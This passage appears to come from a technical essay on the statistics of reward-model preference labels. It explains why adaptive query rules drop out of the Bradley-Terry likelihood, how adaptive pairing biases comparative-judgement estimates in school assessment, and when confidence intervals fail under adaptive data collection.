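which is not the probability of the ranking. Three independent labels could also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Independence gives the two possible cycles a combined probability of 0.127, although no ranking can produce either.

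Each factor is still correct on its own, because under Plackett-Luce the probability that A ranks above B is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). The score therefore has mean zero, and with enough independent rankings the estimate approaches the true rewards, but its standard error is wrong. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimate as a quasi-maximum-likelihood estimate from a misspecified model.

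To see by how much, suppose all three true rewards are 0, and the analyst knows B's and C's but must estimate A's. Two of the pairs involve A, and each provides 0.25 units of information, 0.5 in total. If the labels were independent, the variance of the score would also be 0.5. But A beats both B and C with probability 1/3, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give, because a response that beat B probably had an early event and so probably beat C too. This correlation raises the variance of the score to 2/3.

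The usual variance formula, one over the information, requires the information and the score's variance to be equal, a condition that Reid calls the second Bartlett identity. Here it fails, so the analyst needs the sandwich formula, which uses both quantities:

variance of the estimate ≈ (variance of the score) / (information)².

For n rankings, the variance is 2.67/n, but the usual formula gives 2/n. A nominal 95% interval from the usual formula would therefore contain the true reward about 91% of the time. With ten responses per ranking, that coverage would be only 69%.

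The Plackett-Luce likelihood is a partial likelihood and needs no such correction, because it already conditions B's chance of coming second on A having come first. In this example the variance of its estimate is 2.57/n, slightly lower than with the pairs. If three different people had answered the three questions separately, the labels would be independent and the usual formula would apply to the pairs as well.

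### What the logistic form adds

For a label on a single pair, the prompt-level shift cancels in any model where the label depends only on r₁ − r₂. The logistic form can also cancel differences in how strictly a person judges each prompt. Suppose a person accepts a response with probability σ(r − δ), where the strictness δ varies by prompt, and we keep only the cases in which exactly one of two responses is accepted. If responses 1 and 2 have rewards 1 and 0, response 1 is the accepted one with probability 0.731, whether δ is 0 or 2. Hamilton and colleagues prove this in general, starting from Georg Rasch's model of exam results. With the normal distribution function Φ in place of σ, the probability is 0.841 for δ = 0 and 0.890 for δ = 2, so the strictness does not cancel.

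The shared formula does not show that a hazard is part of how people form preferences. Nagpal goes from the formula to an assumption of proportional hazards, but this does not follow, because many assumptions besides proportional hazards also imply the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues list more than twenty motivations for the model, including a sudden-death shoot-out in which two teams keep taking shots until one scores and the other misses. Labels on pairs can show that the log-odds are not a difference of rewards, which would be a serious failure, but they cannot test a hazard because they contain no event times.

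### Probit labels have the same tolerance

A model without the hazard form should lose the tolerance for past-dependent selection if that form is the source of it. The probit model assumes Thurstone's normal noise, so it replaces σ(r₁ − r₂) with Φ(r₁ − r₂). Hamilton and colleagues note that the probit and Bradley-Terry models usually give very similar fits in practice.

Let F be any smooth function that turns a reward gap g = θ·d into the probability that a person prefers response 1. The score of one label is

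w(g) (y − F(g)) d, where w(g) = F′(g) / [F(g)(1 − F(g))].

For the logistic function, w(g) = 1, so the score is (y − p)d, as given earlier. For other functions, the weight varies with the gap. In both cases, w(g) and d are fixed once the rule has picked the pair. If F gives the right probability for the next label whatever happened earlier, then y − F(g) has mean zero given the past, and so does the whole score.

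In a third model, each response scores points at a constant rate, exp(r₁) or exp(r₂), and the first to reach three points wins. Requiring only one point gives the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of points required grows, with the scale adjusted to match, the model approaches the probit model, a connection that Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Stern. The table uses a pair with a reward gap of 1 and d = 1.

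| Model | Probability that response 1 wins | Score if it wins | Score if it loses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to one point (Bradley-Terry) | 0.731 | +0.269 | −0.731 | 0 |
| First to three points | 0.876 | +0.260 | −1.832 | 0 |
| Normal noise (probit) | 0.841 | +0.288 | −1.525 | 0 |

The waiting time for three points does not have a constant hazard, and the race to three is not a Cox model with relative hazards exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). Its score still has mean zero because the query rule is predictable and the model gives the label the correct probability. The query rule also drops out of the likelihood in all three models, for reasons that do not involve F. The logit behaves differently from the probit when selection depends on the label itself, but the third premise excludes that case.

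### No clock and no survivors

Pairwise labelling has no real event times, but they matter little for fitting the model. To fit a conditional logistic regression, the routine on R Documentation's *clogit* page sets every time to 1, puts each group in its own stratum and calls the Cox program. Preference labels also lack the real intervals between events that Cox left out of his analysis.

With separate pair labels, responses also do not stay at risk from one query to the next. In the four-patient example, patients 3 and 4 were still alive after the first death, so they belonged to both risk sets. Similarly, the responses in a ranked list stay at risk until they are placed. But a response that wins one pair comparison can appear in the next, lose there, and win again when another person sees the original pair.

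The doctor could only withdraw patients from an existing group, whereas the query rule assembles each risk set from the whole pool. A pair that the rule doesn't select is not a censored observation, because nobody was about to label it. The closest equivalent to a patient lost to follow-up is a person who sees a pair, forms a preference and then skips the question.

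## Why a query rule based on past labels drops out of the likelihood

The argument's third premise is that query rules use only past data. If a rule does, the analyst can ignore it when fitting the rewards. We can prove this with just the product rule of probability, without hazards or partial likelihood.

### Two factors per round

Each round adds a pair and a label to the record. Write pastₜ for all the pairs and labels before round t. The probability of the whole record is then

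∏ₜ P(pairₜ | pastₜ) × P(labelₜ | pairₜ, pastₜ; θ).

The first factor describes the query rule. A program picks the pair using the logged labels, the current estimate θ̂ and perhaps some random numbers. The true θ is not among its inputs. It did influence the earlier labels, but once those are given, the program would pick in the same way whatever θ was. The second factor is the Bradley-Terry probability, provided that the answer to a given question doesn't depend on earlier answers. The log-likelihood is therefore

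constant + Σₜ log P(labelₜ | pairₜ; θ),

which is what the analyst would maximise if the pairs had been random.

Suppose there is a single feature and the first pair has d = 1. If response 1 wins, the rule selects a pair with d = 3 next. Otherwise, it selects the first pair again for a different person to label. If response 1 wins both times, the likelihood is σ(θ)σ(3θ), which is 0.696 at θ = 1 and 0.25 at θ = 0, so the data favour θ = 1 by 2.8 to 1. If the rule had selected the d = 3 pair with probability 0.9 after the first win, both likelihoods would be multiplied by 0.9 and their ratio would be the same.

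Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, derive this factorisation for school assessment. Chipeta and Diggle (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, give a version for choosing where to measure something that varies across a region. In their own project on malaria around a national park in Malawi, they use the results so far to decide which households to sample next.

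The choice of pair adds no information about θ beyond the earlier labels, which are already in the likelihood. An entropy rule tends to choose pairs with similar true rewards, so choice and rewards are correlated, but only through those labels. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (2015) states the general point that the design and the unknown quantity are dependent, but conditionally independent given the measurements.

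### Should the selection term go back in?

In *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary maximum likelihood is incompatible with active learning. They say the selection term drops out only because analysts wrongly assume the data are independent, and they add it back as log P(selected batch | past; θ).

The selection term dropped out of the factorisation above without any assumption that pairs are chosen independently across rounds. The disagreement with Kalkanli and colleagues is over which parameters the selection rule uses. They evaluate the selection probability at each candidate θ, as though the rule had used the true parameters, but a real rule uses the estimate available at the time.

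Including the extra term can change the estimate substantially. Suppose half the pool consists of pairs with the same unknown reward gap g, and the other half of pairs whose gap is known to be 1. The initial model estimates g as 0, so an entropy rule selects 100 pairs with gap g. Response 1 wins 88 of them. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates g as log(88/12) = 1.99, which gives a fitted probability of 0.88. Adding the extra term, in the softmax form that Kalkanli and colleagues use to approximate top-k selection, lowers the estimate to 1.21 and the fitted probability to 0.77. A batch ten times as large with the same share of wins would give the same estimates. The estimate is lower with the extra term because the selection then counts as evidence that the gap is small, even though the rule chose these pairs only because the initial estimate of g was poor.

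They nevertheless report higher accuracy with the extra term. On image, text and tabular classification tasks, with 100 labels and an entropy rule, accuracy improved by an average of 6% when they queried one example at a time and 10.5% when they queried batches of ten. A likely reason is that the term rewards uncertain predictions at the labelled points, which restrains overconfidence in a network trained on very little data. The term can therefore be useful as a penalty even though it isn't part of the likelihood. Their theorem that it reduces the variance of the estimates assumes that it is.

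### What Cox had to discard

The factor Cox discarded contains the parameter of interest, β. In week 7 of the leukaemia study, 17 treated and 12 control patients were at risk, so the total relapse rate was λ₀(t)(17 + 12e^β). This is 29λ₀(t) if β = 0 and about 80λ₀(t) if β = 1.65. Anyone who knew the baseline hazard could therefore learn about β from the time until the next relapse. Reid writes out the full likelihood, in which β and the accumulated baseline hazard appear together in each patient's probability of surviving to a given time. Cox therefore had to argue that, when the baseline is unknown, leaving out the times loses little information about β.

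In active querying, Cox's Xₜ is the pair and Sₜ is its label. The discarded factors are the probabilities of choosing each pair given the past. They contain neither θ nor an unknown function, so the partial likelihood equals the full likelihood up to a constant factor. Partial likelihood theory covers this case, but it was built for the harder one in which they may contain either. The loss of information in Pereira and Lindley's counter-example cannot happen here, because the discarded factors contain no information about θ.

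### Ignorable selection

Statisticians have had a general account of this since Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. To apply it here, imagine that every pair in the pool has an answer that a person would give if asked, and that the query rule reveals only some of these answers. For likelihood and Bayesian inference, two conditions are sufficient:

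- The missing answers are "missing at random". Given the answers the analyst has, the probability of the observed pattern of queries doesn't depend on the answers the analyst lacks.
- The parameters of the selection process are distinct from θ, so that knowing one set would not restrict the other.

The likelihood then splits into one function of the selection parameters and another of θ. The analyst doesn't need to know the selection parameters, which might include how much randomness the developers put into the rule. The name "at random" is misleading, since a deterministic rule that always picks the pair with the highest entropy satisfies the condition.

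Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had been using the term for two conditions. The weaker one concerns only the pattern of missing data that occurred. The stronger one must hold for every pattern and every data set that could have occurred. A query rule that uses only logged labels meets the stronger condition, because it has no access to the missing answers in any run. Modelling the rule therefore doesn't change the maximum-likelihood estimate in any possible run.

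The analyst still needs the data that the rule used. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (2026) finds that when researchers choose some events from a catalogue for follow-up observation, their decisions cancel from the analysis as long as it conditions on all the data used to make them. For example, suppose half of a group of annotators prefer the concise response with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The rule asks an annotator a second, similar question only if they preferred the concise response the first time. Of those second answers, 82% favour the concise response, compared with 50% if the whole group were asked. A model of the annotators' differences fitted to both answers correctly accounts for this selection. An analyst who kept only the second answers would greatly overestimate the group's preference for concise responses.

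If annotators do not differ in this way, and each label depends only on its pair and θ, leaving out early labels only reduces precision. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) uses a pilot study to choose a query design, then treats that design as fixed in the second-stage likelihood. The second-stage observations are not independent overall, because they share a design chosen from random pilot data, but this causes no difficulty when the analysis conditions on those data.

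### Batches and generated responses

With batches, the rule picks many pairs before seeing any of their labels. Round t then contributes

P(batchₜ | pastₜ) × ∏ P(label | pair; θ),

where the product covers the pairs in the batch. The first factor is free of θ for the same reason as before. The product form requires people to answer the questions in a batch independently. If the labels come from one person's ranking, the Plackett-Luce probability of that ranking replaces the product.

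Developers also often generate the candidate responses with the language model they are training, which has itself learned from earlier labels. If πₜ(y | x) is the probability that the current model generates response y to prompt x, the selection factor becomes

P(x | pastₜ) × πₜ(y₁ | x) × πₜ(y₂ | x) × P(the rule queries this pair | candidates, pastₜ).

The model's weights were trained on logged labels, so once those labels are given, this expression does not contain θ. The analyst doesn't need to be able to calculate it. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) allows any algorithm to choose the next question, including autoregressive models such as most language models, and absorbs the algorithm's probabilities into a constant in the same way.

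Retraining the reward model's internal features between rounds does not change this argument. The analyst computes the probability of every label, old or new, under the reward function currently being fitted. The features the rule used when it chose the pairs affect only the rule's own factor in the likelihood.

### When people pick the pairs

A person who picks pairs may already know something about the rewards that isn't in the recorded data. Suppose a user sees three responses, A, B and C, and sends two of them to an expert, who says which is better. The user picks each pair with probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of its two rewards. This probability depends on θ, so the choice of pair is evidence about the rewards. In Rubin's terms, the selection parameters are no longer distinct from θ.

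The picks can provide substantial evidence. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are all 0, and the analyst knows those of A and B. Each pick then provides 0.222 units of Fisher information about C's reward. The expert's label provides 0.25 units when C is in the pair, which happens two thirds of the time, so it provides 0.167 units on average. An analyst who discards the picks therefore loses 57% of the information.

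Partial likelihood is needed here. The expert's label still has its Bradley-Terry probability given the pair, so the product of the label factors is a valid partial likelihood, though no longer the full likelihood. Including the users' picks would require a model of how users choose, and a wrong model could distort the rewards. Cox faced much the same problem with his unknown baseline hazard.

However, the expert has to make a fresh judgement. Suppose the user instead ranks the three responses privately, puts forward the top two and reports their order as the label. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and the ranking follows a Plackett-Luce model, A beats B in 69.3% of the cases where those two come top, compared with the Bradley-Terry probability of 73.1%. The Bradley-Terry label factor is wrong here because the same passing impressions decided both the pick and the label.

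Choosing a pair because of what its label will be can do much more damage. Suppose two candidate pairs each have a true reward gap of 1, so the better response wins with probability 0.731. An operator has seen the labeller's draft answers and picks a pair in which the worse response is about to win, if there is one. The better response then wins only if it was going to win in both pairs, which has probability 0.731² = 0.534. As labels accumulate, the estimated gap approaches 0.14 instead of 1. The missing answers are not missing at random, because the choice of pair depends on answers that the log doesn't contain. Discarding labels after seeing them can cause the same problem.

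Educational testing includes both harmless and harmful selection. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, apply Rubin's conditions to adaptive tests, in which a program chooses questions based on earlier answers, and to questions that examinees skip or choose for themselves. Examinees may well choose the questions they expect to get right. Liu and Wang, in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, consider the resulting missing answers probably non-ignorable and propose a model that accounts for the choice.

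### The score has mean zero

The argument that gave Cox's score and the probit score a mean of zero also works for a logged rule. The choice of pair fixes d, so at the true θ

E[(y − p)d | past, pair] = (p − p)d = 0.

This holds for every pair the rule might pick, so it also holds on average when the pick is random. Gill notes that Cox's 1975 paper showed the same for partial likelihoods.

We can check this in the two-round example by listing every possible record. The true θ is 1, and the rule chooses d = 3 for the second round if response 1 wins the first, or d = 1 again if it loses.

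| First label | Second pair | Second label | Probability | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | d = 3 | Win | 0.696 | +0.411 |
| Win | d = 3 | Loss | 0.035 | −2.589 |
| Loss | d = 1 | Win | 0.197 | −0.462 |
| Loss | d = 1 | Loss | 0.072 | −1.462 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the total scores average to zero, apart from rounding.

Each factor in the Bradley-Terry product conditions only on what had happened by that round, as in Cox's model. Conditioning on the complete list of pairs would give a different probability, because the second pair reveals the first label. If the list is d = 1 followed by d = 3, the probability of two wins given the list is 0.953, whereas the product is 0.696. The product is therefore not the probability of the labels given all the pairs, although people sometimes describe it that way.

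### Bayesian and frequentist readings

A Bayesian analyst multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution for θ and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The query rule's factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels in the rescaling. Seaman and colleagues prove that this also works when the rule has unknown settings, as long as they are independent of θ in the prior. The posterior is therefore the same as if the experimenter had fixed the same pairs in advance.

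The likelihood principle leads to the same conclusion, because the rule changes the likelihood only by a constant factor. The principle has several versions, and a Bayesian need not accept them all. Steel derives one version from two standard Bayesian commitments (updating by conditionalisation and maximising expected utility) and a premise about how evidence bears on decisions.

Frequentists reply that a guarantee such as 95% coverage is about all the records that could have occurred, which depend on the query rule. Under the adaptive rule in the table, a loss on the first pair is never followed by a question about d = 3, but under a fixed plan of d = 1 and then d = 3, it always is. The estimates therefore have different distributions under the two plans. To ignore the selection process in statements about sampling distributions, Rubin requires the data to be "observed at random" as well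 as missing at random. Together, the two conditions mean that the pattern of queries doesn't depend on the answers, which rules out adaptive querying.

Standard errors can be calculated without knowing the query rule. At θ = 1, the two pairs provide 0.603 units of information if the first label is a win and 0.393 if it is a loss. The average over repetitions is 0.547, but calculating it requires knowing the rule. Seaman and colleagues recommend the observed information, which depends only on the data collected, so an analyst whose first label was a loss should use 0.393.

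Using the observed information doesn't guarantee that intervals have correct coverage, and neither does a Bayesian analysis. Du and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Bayesian intervals from adaptive data approach the usual ones (the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error) as data accumulate, for any reasonable prior. But if the accumulated information, suitably scaled, doesn't converge to a fixed value, the usual intervals can have the wrong coverage, and then the Bayesian intervals do too. This happens with Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current probability that it is the best. When an experimenter uses it in batches to choose between two options with equal true means, the average observed outcomes are not normally distributed even in large samples. These theorems cover linear models with normal outcomes and repeated choices among separate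 options, so they don't directly establish what happens when many pairs share the parameters of one Bradley-Terry model.

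## A mean-zero score can still give a biased estimate

Suppose people prefer responses A and B equally often. Under the query rule, one person labels the pair, and a second person labels it only if the first preferred B. Let y = 1 if a person prefers A and y = 0 if they prefer B. Each label then adds y − 1/2 to the score.

| Labels | Probability | Total score | Share of wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
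| A | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, then B | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |

The average score is 1/4 + 0 − 1/4 = 0, as it must be for a rule that uses only past labels. But A's average share of wins is 0.625, although its true probability of winning is 0.5.

The error in the share is the total score divided by the number of labels. If A wins the first label, the rule stops and the score is divided by one. Two wins for B give a score twice as large, but it is divided by two. In a model with many parameters, Fisher information replaces the number of labels, and the error in the estimate is roughly the score divided by the information. An adaptive rule makes the score and the information depend on the same labels, so a mean-zero score doesn't guarantee a mean-zero error.

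The bias carries over to rewards. If the analyst adds half a win to each side to keep the estimates finite, the estimated reward gap between A and B averages 0.15 instead of 0. It would average 0 if two people were asked every time. The bias is worse under a rule that keeps asking until A wins, where A's share averages log 2, or 0.693. Hamilton and Tawn point to the same contrast in textbook statistics, where the share of successes is unbiased if the number of trials is fixed but biased if trials continue until a fixed number of successes.

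Pooling labels reduces the bias. If the rule handles 1,000 such pairs separately, it collects about 1,500 labels, of which A-type responses win about 750. The average of the 1,000 separate shares is still about 0.625, but the pooled share is about 0.5. So the bias fades when many labels inform the same parameter, but persists when each parameter has only a few labels of its own. Reward models fall between these cases because all pairs share the last layer's weights, but there may be thousands of weights and only a few hundred labels per round.

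### Adaptive pairing in schools

Educational assessment provides the best evidence on how large the bias can be. In comparative judgement, examiners compare two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices estimates each piece's strength, which corresponds to the reward. In adaptive comparative judgement, a program pairs pieces that seem similar in strength so far. Each piece has its own parameter and perhaps 20 comparisons, so adding more pieces doesn't reduce the bias.

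Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments of 100 items whose true strengths had a standard deviation of 2. Each item was compared once in each of 20 rounds, the number that the platform No More Marking asks of schools. They paired items either at random or by a Swiss tournament, as in chess, where the first round is random and each later round pairs items with similar numbers of wins. They ran 1,000 assessments for each combination of schedule and strength distribution (normal, bimodal or skewed).

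An item that wins all its comparisons has an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate, so analysts usually add a penalty that pulls estimates together. Hamilton and Tawn compared four:

- The win-ratio penalty, or ε-adjustment, is the usual choice in the field. It moves each item's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons, so that 20 wins out of 20 become 19.7.
- The all-pairs penalty, or α-adjustment, adds a tiny imaginary win in each direction between every two items. These add up to 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per item.
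- The dummy-item penalty gives each item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary item of average strength.
- Firth's penalty adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. In a fixed design, this removes the largest term in the bias.

With random pairing, all four penalties kept the bias small. With Swiss pairing, the estimates under all four were too spread out, with strong items rated too high and weak items too low. The all-pairs penalty had notably less bias and error than the others, and was the only one whose estimates had a standard deviation close to the true value of 2.

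### Why pairing near-equals stretches the scale

In an extreme example of this problem, 100 equally good items are paired at random in round one, so luck alone produces 50 winners and 50 losers. From then on, the rule compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers.

Every comparison between the two groups is now a win for the same group, so the estimated gap between them is infinite, however many rounds follow. The later rounds show that the items within each group are about equal, but they provide no evidence about whether the winners as a group are overrated. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang and colleagues, gives the general condition, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. A finite estimate exists only if, however one splits the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

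Random pairing would produce about 480 more comparisons between the groups over the next 19 rounds, and each group would win about half. Fitting a single strength to each group, without any penalty, would then give a gap of 0.19.

With the segregated pairing, the same two-group fit gives a gap of 4.2 under the win-ratio penalty and 2.0 under the all-pairs penalty, although the true gap is zero. The win-ratio penalty is weak here because it depends on an item's share of wins. When items are mostly compared with their equals, all shares are close to one half, even for items with very high fitted scores. The all-pairs penalty adds imaginary results between the two groups, where the rule had stopped collecting real ones.

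The effect is milder in a real Swiss tournament, because items that win and then lose are paired with items that lose and then win. But early results still determine the pairings, so an item that wins early by luck then faces highly rated opponents. Losing to them lowers its rating only a little, and beating them raises it further.

### The essays

Critics of early work on this bias objected that its simulations could be unrealistic. Bramley and Vitello therefore collected real data in 2019, which Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed. Eighteen examiners compared 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. A program chose the pairs, gradually moving from random ones to the most informative ones, with about 14 judgements per essay. Sixteen other examiners judged the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 judgements per essay. Examiners from the first group also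 compared nearly all the possible pairs among 20 of the essays. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated strengths.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win-ratio | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| All-pairs, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
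| All-pairs, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the estimated spread of the essays is three times as large with the adaptive data as with the combined data. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale, compared with 82% on the combined scale. The combined data include the adaptive comparisons, so they are not a fully independent benchmark, but the random data alone give a similar spread under every penalty except the strongest.

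In the random pairs, eight essays won or lost every comparison, so they have no finite estimate without a penalty. Maximum likelihood can be badly biased on sparse data under any schedule, and the adaptive schedule made this bias much worse. No single penalty is right for both schedules, because the strength of 0.5 that suits the adaptive data shrinks the estimates from the random data too far.

A stretched reward scale would matter when training a language model. The usual objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, is the expected reward minus a constant τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Multiplying every reward by three has the same effect as dividing τ by three, so the model would move further than the developers intended. We can't tell from the essays how much active querying stretches a reward model's scale, because the reward model's pairs share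 parameters, unlike the essay pairs.

### How a stretched scale inflated reliability

The bias went unnoticed for some years because it made the results look better. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) recounts the history from inside the project that developed the method at Goldsmiths, University of London. In the project's 2009 trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design and technology portfolios. After four Swiss rounds, the program chose pairs with an estimated gap of about 0.67, where the odds are 2 to 1 that the better portfolio wins. Such a pair provides 90% as much information as an evenly matched one.

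The trial reported a reliability of 0.95, very high for school assessment. The statistic, called scale separation reliability, is the proportion of the variance in the estimated strengths that reflects real differences:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the estimates).

The portfolios had a standard deviation of almost 3 and an average uncertainty of 0.67. The ratio was 4.45, which gives a reliability of 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. But in this formula, any stretching of the scale counts as real differences. With the same uncertainty and half the spread, the reliability would have been 0.80. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

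A direct check of reliability is to have two separate panels judge the same work and correlate their results. If the reported reliability is accurate, the correlation should be about as high. In two mathematics studies with the same software, Kimbell reports reliabilities of around 0.9 and correlations of 0.86 and 0.87. But for essays from the International Baccalaureate, the reliability was 0.95 and the correlation only 0.64.

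Digital Assess, the company that ran the software, responded by making the pairing less adaptive. Its researchers recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the two pieces, instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the reliability figure before 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Wider gaps lose much of the efficiency that adaptive pairing was meant to provide, because a comparison at a gap of 1.5 gives about 60% as much information as one between evenly matched pieces, and a comparison at 2.5 gives only 28%.

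Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds would deal with the inflation, but also asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile when random pairing is safe and needs only more rounds. The company's simulations suggest that it can be. With expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability in about ten fewer rounds. According to Hamilton and Tawn, No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

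### Correcting the estimate

Hamilton and Tawn offer a theoretical reason why the all-pairs penalty works. An adaptive schedule is more likely to compare items of similar strength, so they propose an approximate likelihood that includes the probability of each round's pairings as a function of the true strengths. The all-pairs penalty has nearly the same shape as that probability.

This is hard to reconcile with their own factorisation, in which the pairings drop out of the exact likelihood. The selection term that Kalkanli and colleagues added for active learning has the same problem. A simpler explanation is that the penalty shrinks the estimates, most strongly for the large gaps between items that the schedule rarely compares.

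Firth's penalty fails in an adaptive design because removing the leading bias requires the expected information. The expected information equals the observed information in a fixed Bradley-Terry design, but in an adaptive design it depends on every schedule the rule might have produced. Hamilton and Tawn therefore had to use the observed information instead.

Their preferred correction is a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulation:

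1. Fit the strengths to the real data, with a penalty if necessary.
2. Simulate the whole assessment again as if these strengths were true. Keep the real first-round pairs, and let the rule choose the later pairs from the simulated results.
3. Fit the strengths to the simulated data, and repeat the simulation, 40 times in their tests.
4. Subtract the average difference between the simulated estimates and the original ones from the original estimates.

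In the Swiss tournaments, this brought the bias close to zero for all three distributions and every penalty used in the first step. With random pairing, it made little difference. The simulations also provide confidence intervals without assuming that the estimates are normally distributed.

The accuracy of the initial fit limits the bootstrap correction. In the two-label example, when A's true probability of winning is p, the bias is p(1 − p)/2. The bootstrap uses the estimated share in place of p, so it leaves an estimate of 1 or 0 unchanged and lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.375. When p is 0.5, the average estimate falls from 0.625 to 0.594, which is still too high because two labels give so little information about p.

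The bootstrap also requires the query rule, because it simulates other records that the rule might have produced. An analyst can compute the likelihood, by contrast, without knowing how the pairs were chosen. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply their method to the essays because the details of the pairing program were not available. To correct a reward model this way, a developer would have to keep the code, settings and intermediate models of every round, and repeat the querying and retraining many times.

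### When more labels do not help

Many biases vanish as data accumulate, but a query rule can prevent this if it stops selecting the response pairs whose labels would correct an error. Consistency, or convergence to the truth, requires information to keep growing in every direction that affects the rewards of interest.

In one example, two pairs have unrelated reward gaps, both truly zero. The rule starts with four labels on each pair, then always labels the pair with the higher predictive entropy. As before, the analyst adds half a win to each side. In 22% of runs, exactly one pair's first four labels split 4–0 or 0–4, giving it a fitted probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The other pair then has higher entropy and receives the next label. Further labels bring its estimate closer to 0.5, which keeps its entropy higher, so the rule almost never returns to the first pair, whose estimated gap stays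 at 2.2 or −2.2 even after a million labels.

The score has mean zero throughout this experiment, but one of its components stops changing after four labels, and so does the information about that component.

Past-aware D-optimality would not get stuck like this. If each pair has its own gap and we ignore the added half-wins, one more label on a pair with n labels raises the log-determinant by log(1 + 1/n), so the rule picks the pair with fewer labels. Occasional random queries would also help, as long as they continue throughout the experiment.

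The classic conditions come from linear regression. *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) allowed each set of explanatory variables to depend on all earlier outcomes. For least-squares estimates to be consistent, the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated matrix Σ ddᵀ, which measures the information about the least explored direction, must grow without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The second requirement is mild. If the best explored direction has a million units of information, the logarithm is about 14, so a rule can concentrate heavily on a few directions as long as it keeps exploring the others.

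Lai's *Asymptotic Properties of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* extends the results to outcomes of the form yᵢ = fᵢ(θ) + εᵢ, where the past determines the function fᵢ and the error εᵢ has mean zero given the past. Bradley-Terry labels have this form, with fᵢ(θ) = σ(θ·dᵢ), although Lai's estimates minimise squared error instead of the log-loss. So under the right conditions, adaptive querying with a correct model can recover the true weights. Those conditions concern the pairs the rule actually picks, and a rule that uses only past labels can still fail to meet them.

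### When a normal interval is wrong

Consistency doesn't make the usual 95% interval correct. Lai and Wei's condition for normality is that the accumulated information must settle. In *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, a 2021 paper on this problem, the condition appears as the existence of a non-random sequence that tracks the information. With one parameter, this means that there are numbers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, fixed in advance, such that

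(information after t labels) / bₜ → 1

in probability. Survival analysis has the same requirement for the accumulated variance of Cox's score.

A natural way to save labels breaks this condition. Suppose a pair is truly 50:50. We collect 100 labels and compute a 95% interval for the probability that response 1 wins. If the interval excludes 0.5, we treat the winner as clear and move on to other pairs. Otherwise we collect 100 more labels and then stop. The information about this pair is therefore not fixed, since it ends up at 25 or 50 units depending on the labels. Because the pair is truly 50:50, we stop early only when the labels are misleading, so the final interval contains the truth in about 92% of repetitions instead of 95%. If we can check up to ten times, once every 100 labels, coverage falls to about 81%.

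The best-studied failures come from bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options, called arms, to earn high outcomes while learning which arm is best. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proved that the ordinary least-squares estimate is not asymptotically normal on data from standard bandit algorithms when there is no unique best arm. Treating it as normal can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often and tests that too often find a difference where none exists.

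If one arm is better, the algorithm eventually chooses it nearly all the time, in every repetition. But if two arms are equally good, chance results early on determine how often it chooses each one, so the shares differ between repetitions even in very long experiments. This failure of the theory matters because researchers often want to test whether two options are equal.

Small differences between the means can also make intervals unreliable. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* constructs a version of Thompson sampling that meets Lai and Wei's condition for every fixed pair of means, and uses it to argue for uniformly valid intervals. Under a pointwise guarantee, the normal approximation eventually becomes good for any given difference. But the number of observations needed can grow without limit as the difference approaches zero, so at any actual sample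 size the interval may still be wrong for some small differences.

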